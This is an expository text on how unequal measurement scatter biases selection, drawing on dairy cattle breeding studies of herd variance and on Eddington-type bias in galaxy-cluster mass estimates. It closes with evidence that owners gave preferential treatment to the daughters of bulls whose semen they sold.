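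### Why milk records vary more in some herds

Breeders look for animals with a high breeding value, meaning genes that will give their offspring high yields. They estimate it from the milk records of the animal and its relatives, mainly by comparing each cow with others in the same herd. A cow's yield also depends on feed, health and luck, and this environmental part is the error. Heritability is the share of the variance in yield that comes from genes.

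Yields usually vary more in high-yielding herds. Muasya, Ilatsia and colleagues (2007), in *Heterogeneity of variance and its implications on dairy cattle breeding*, sorted 116 Holstein-Friesian herds into three production environments by the mean and standard deviation of their yields. The table gives the variances for each environment, in thousands of kg², and the heritabilities calculated from them.

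| Production environment | Total variance | Genetic variance | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 708 | 112 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 967 | 210 | 0.22 |
| High | 2,229 | 690 | 0.31 |

Some of the rise in total variance occurred because the herds were sorted by standard deviation. But genetic variance grew sixfold while the remaining variance grew 2.6-fold, so records from the most variable herds were the most informative about genes. *Heterogeneity of variances by herd production level*, a thesis from Iowa State University, reports the same pattern across three levels of production. Visscher (1991), in *Estimation of Genetic Parameters in Dairy Cattle Using an Animal Model*, suggests one possible cause. If farmers give their better cows more feed, differences in feed add to the genetic differences between cows, and breeders count both as genetic variance.

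The spread sometimes rises less steeply. *Adjustment for Heterogeneity of Variance for Milk Yield of Holstein Cows* (Teixeira, Freitas and colleagues, 2002) found that in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, the total variance roughly doubled as average yields rose from 4,000 to 10,000 kg. If the standard deviation had been proportional to yield, the variance would have risen more than sixfold. In the formula σ(v) = a · v^b, where v is the herd's average yield, the exponent b is therefore nearer 0.4 than 1.

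In all these studies, the spread depends on the herd, not directly on the cow's own breeding value. A herd can have a high average because of good management rather than good genes. Dairy selection therefore resembles the earlier case of two groups of applicants whom an evaluator judges with unequal precision.

### Hill's analysis of unequal groups

In 1984 the geneticist W. G. Hill analysed selection from groups with unequal variance in animal breeding. As Visscher recounts, Hill assumed the same heritability in every group and calculated how many of the selected animals would come from the more variable groups. These groups supply more than their share, as do the less precisely judged applicants.

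In an invented example, half of all cows live in uniform herds, where yields have a standard deviation of 1, and half in variable herds, where it is 1.5. The two halves have equally good genes on average, and heritability in the uniform herds is 0.25. Breeders keep the 1 per cent of cows that exceed their herd's average by the most. A cow must yield at least 3.11 more than her herd's average to be kept, which is 3.11 standard deviations in a uniform herd but only 2.07 in a variable one. About 95 per cent of the selected cows therefore come from variable herds.

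Whether this is a mistake depends on why those herds vary more. In the next table, a larger genetic variance means the same genes make a bigger difference to yield, so breeding values are comparable between herds. Standardising means dividing each cow's deviation by its herd's standard deviation. The losses are relative to the best possible use of the records.

| What varies more in variable herds | Heritability there | Best share to select from them | Gain lost with raw records | Gain lost after standardising |
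|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes and environment in proportion | 0.25 | 50% | 7% | None |
| Environment only | 0.11 | 5% | 30% | 9% |
| Genes only | 0.67 | 98% | 0.1% | 11% |

Hill's assumption of equal heritability corresponds to the first row, where standardising is exactly right. In the second row the extra variance is all error, so breeders who select on raw records take almost all their cows from the herds with the least reliable records. Standardising removes most of the resulting loss but still gives unreliable records too much weight. In the third row raw records are almost ideal, because the more variable herds are also the ones where a high yield is the strongest evidence about a cow's genes, and standardising would discard that information.

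### How much progress breeders lost

In *Aspects of Selection for Performance in Several Environments with Heterogeneous Variances*, Garrick and Van Vleck (1987) calculated the losses for realistic breeding schemes, using three environments and two sets of variances. The first set came from dairy records in the northeastern United States, where heritability rose from 0.13 in the least variable environment to 0.27 in the most variable. In the second set, which they constructed, only the environmental variance rose, so heritability fell from 0.35 to 0.15.

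They first considered bulls judged by 15 daughters each, where some bulls had all their daughters in one environment. The table gives the share of genetic gain that breeders would lose by assuming equal variances in every environment.

| Bulls kept | Heritability rises with variance | Heritability falls with variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 8% |

As in the example above, the loss is small unless the extra variance is error, and it grows as selection becomes stricter.

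Garrick and Van Vleck then modelled a breeding programme with 750,000 cows, of which 900 a year become mothers of young bulls. When only the error grew, the correct method selected 176 of these cows from the most variable environment, while the method that assumed equal variances selected 453. Assuming equal variances reduced yearly genetic progress by only 3 per cent, from 0.183 to 0.177 standard deviations. The gain from choosing bull mothers fell by about 6 per cent, but the gain from choosing bulls fell by only about 1 per cent, because each bull had daughters in all three environments and errors that would have favoured one environment largely averaged out.

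These are model calculations, not measurements of progress in real herds. They also depend on breeders knowing which kind of variance is growing, and transforming the yields can change the answer. Garrick and Van Vleck note that their second set resembles estimates from an earlier study that used logarithms of the yields. Taking logarithms can change the ranking here because breeders compare cows with herdmates and combine relatives' records. It can make selection worse if the more variable herds have the higher heritability.

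Visscher tested several corrections on 7,720 cows in 26 large British herds, using the fat yield from each cow's first period of milk production. Assuming that all herds had the same heritability, 13 of the 26 had a variance significantly different from the overall figure. That number fell to eight after a logarithmic transformation and to one after standardisation. The logarithmic transformation overcorrected, because the correlation between a herd's average yield and its spread had been 0.71, while on the log scale the correlation between the average and the variance was −0.28. This would lead breeders to underrate the best cows in high-yielding herds.

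Heritability was much harder to compare between herds. The estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.80, but their average standard error was 0.19 and they did not differ significantly. *Heterogeneity of variance and dairy cattle breeding* (Visscher and Hill, 1992) therefore recommends correcting each herd's total variance and usually assuming the same heritability for every herd, because a single herd has too few cows to show how much of its variance is error.

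### The American correction

*Method and Effect of Adjustment for Heterogeneous Variance*, by Wiggans and VanRaden, describes a national correction that the United States introduced in July 1991. The correction estimates each herd's variance and shrinks the estimate towards the average for its region. In a herd where 21 cows with known fathers begin producing milk each year, the regional average gets a third of the weight. The correction then scales each cow's deviation to a common genetic standard deviation. It assumes that heritability rises with the herd's variance, between limits of 0.2 and 0.3, and gives more weight to records from high-variance herds.

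The correction had little effect on the population as a whole. Evaluations with and without it correlated at 0.998 for recent bulls and 0.996 for cows. As a check on accuracy, the correlation between the parents' evaluations and the performance of a bull's daughters rose only from 0.738 to 0.740 for milk and from 0.715 to 0.719 for fat.

The changes were larger at the top of the list. Although the overall correlation was 0.998, four of the top 20 bulls, the ones breeders would most want to use, lost their places. The top 1 per cent of cows came less often from high-variance herds and more often from average ones, as Hill's analysis had predicted. But accuracy rose only slightly, so there is little reason to think that the new choices led to much faster progress.

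### How astronomers overestimate galaxy clusters

A galaxy cluster consists mostly of dark matter, so astronomers usually estimate its mass from something they can observe, such as the X-rays from its hot gas or the number of its galaxies. Among clusters of equal mass, these measurements vary by a roughly lognormal factor, so the multiplicative model applies again, with mass as the true value.

Evrard, Arnault and colleagues (2014), in *A Model for Multi-property Galaxy Cluster Statistics*, derive the resulting bias. Let m be the logarithm of a cluster's true mass and x the logarithm of the mass that its signal indicates. For a given m, x is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. Suppose that over the relevant range the number of clusters falls as the power β of mass, so that it is proportional to e^(−βm). By Bayes' rule, the density of m among clusters with signal x is proportional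 to

exp(−βm − (x − m)² / 2s²).

Completing the square gives a normal distribution with standard deviation s and mean

E[m | x] = x − βs².

Light clusters are more common than heavy ones, so more clusters scatter up to a given signal from lower masses than scatter down from higher ones. With β = 3 and s = 0.2, this lowers the average log mass at that signal by 0.12, which makes a typical cluster about 11 per cent lighter than its signal indicates. The average mass falls short by slightly less, about 10 per cent, because a few heavy clusters raise it. The distinction matters because, as *Cluster Cosmology Redux* notes, astronomers who combine the lensing signals of many clusters measure an average mass, not an average log mass.

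Astronomers call this Eddington bias. According to *Cluster Cosmology Redux* (2023), the name is misleading here because Eddington studied errors in measuring brightness, which better observations can reduce. Clusters of equal mass differ in true brightness, so the bias would remain even with a perfect X-ray telescope.

If β is constant, the bias is the same factor at every signal, so dividing every indicated mass by 1.13 would correct them all. In the earlier example with lognormal value and error, the exaggeration grew with the score. Real cluster numbers, however, fall more steeply at higher masses. Evrard and colleagues add this curvature to the model, which makes the distribution of masses lognormal near the chosen point. For clusters selected by X-rays in the relatively nearby universe, a tenfold increase in indicated mass then means about a ninefold increase in typical true mass.

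### Measured scatter and the quality of the choice

The bias depends strongly on the choice of signal. Evrard and colleagues give β as about 2 for nearby clusters of 2 × 10¹⁴ solar masses and about 3 for those of 5 × 10¹⁴. They take each signal's scatter from an earlier combination of X-ray, microwave and optical observations. The scatter has to be converted if brightness grows faster than mass. X-ray luminosity grows as the power 1.55 of mass, so its scatter of 0.39 in log luminosity at a given mass becomes 0.39/1.55, or 0.25, in log mass.

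The next table applies the formula with β = 3. The last column shows how much less massive the selected clusters are than the same number of truly heaviest ones. If the number of clusters follows a power law in mass, this difference in log mass is βs²/2, half the bias.

| Signal | Scatter in log mass, s | Typical true mass below indicated mass | Typical true mass below best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
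| Hot gas seen against the microwave background | 0.09 | 2% | 1% |
| Improved galaxy count | 0.23 | 15% | 8% |
| X-ray luminosity | 0.25 | 17% | 9% |
| Original galaxy count | 0.45 | 46% | 26% |

The factor of one half arises because scatter multiplies the number of clusters above any indicated mass by e^(β²s²/2). An astronomer who wants the heaviest thousand must therefore set the threshold βs²/2 higher than if the signal were exact, which offsets half of the bias.

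Selection by X-rays works well. A stricter threshold gives heavier clusters, and the chosen clusters are only 9 per cent lighter than those from the best possible selection. But an astronomer who took the indicated masses as true would overestimate the masses and count too many clusters. At s = 0.2, the number of clusters with a given indicated mass is 20 per cent higher than the number that truly have that mass. This is a serious error for anyone who uses cluster counts to study the expansion of the universe.

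For the original galaxy count, the 46 per cent figure is too high because the formula leaves out the steepening of β. Including the steepening lowers the estimated bias to about 40 per cent.

Later surveys have measured the scatter in clusters with independent mass estimates. Astronomers had selected the clusters in *LoCuSS* (2019) by X-ray luminosity, which the paper reports varied the most at a given mass, while the mass of hot gas and the total near-infrared light of the galaxies varied the least. Accounting for the selection by luminosity significantly changed the estimates of scatter. *Weak lensing Analysis of X-Ray-selected XXL Galaxy Groups and Clusters* (2019) also accounts for selection by including the distribution of masses in the selected sample in its statistical model, because X-ray selection excludes more of the lighter clusters at greater distances.

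*Localized massive halo properties in Bahamas and Macsis simulations* (2017) finds that simulated clusters, whose true masses are known, follow the lognormal pattern that Evrard and colleagues assume.

### Checking a score with a second score

A second signal seems an obvious way to check the first, but it can conceal the bias. Suppose astronomers select clusters by X-ray luminosity and then estimate their masses from the number of galaxies. If the two signals have scatters s₁ and s₂ in log mass, and their deviations have a correlation of r among clusters of equal mass, the formula of Evrard and colleagues gives the average log mass that the second signal indicates as

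x − βs₁² + βr·s₁·s₂.

If the two signals' errors are uncorrelated, the second signal reveals the whole bias on average. With β = 3, r = 0.5 and the original galaxy count as the second signal, the last two terms are −0.19 and +0.17. The galaxy count then gives masses only 2 per cent below the X-ray estimate, although the true masses are 17 per cent below it. Clusters that are unusually bright for their mass also tend to have unusually many galaxies, so the galaxy count repeats much of the X-ray estimate's error.

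Nobody had measured this correlation when Evrard and colleagues wrote their paper. They calculated that changing it from −0.5 to 0.5 would raise the most common galaxy count among clusters of a given X-ray luminosity from 62 to 86. Without knowing the correlation, an astronomer cannot tell whether agreement between the two signals means the first was accurate.

### Candidates that cannot respond

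Cows and galaxy clusters do not respond to being ranked, so the relation between score and true value stays the same when selection begins. A chooser can therefore estimate the error's spread from past candidates and apply that estimate to new ones. Breeding for yield also does not directly accumulate environmental error, because a daughter inherits her mother's genes but not her mother's feed.

However, a cattle owner who hopes to sell a bull's semen can respond by giving the bull's daughters better feed and care. Powell, Wiggans and Norman (1994), in *Effect of Sampling Status and Adjustment for Heterogeneous Variance on Bias*, looked for signs of this in the evaluations of 22,930 bulls. They compared the milk yields of each bull's daughters, corrected for herd and other effects, with the yields predicted from the bull's parents.

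For bulls tested by large artificial insemination organisations, which have no incentive to favour particular daughters, the daughters' results were on average 9 kg below the prediction. For other bulls whose semen was sold commercially, they were 37 kg above it. Powell and colleagues attribute the 46 kg difference to preferential treatment, although some of it may reflect real merit, since some bulls entered the second group after their early daughters had done well.

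They had expected the national correction for unequal variance to reduce this difference, because the second group's daughters tended to live in well-managed herds with high yields. The difference was still 46 kg after the correction. Rescaling can correct for unequal spread, but if an owner raises the yields of one bull's daughters above those of their herdmates, the average error in those daughters' records is no longer zero.
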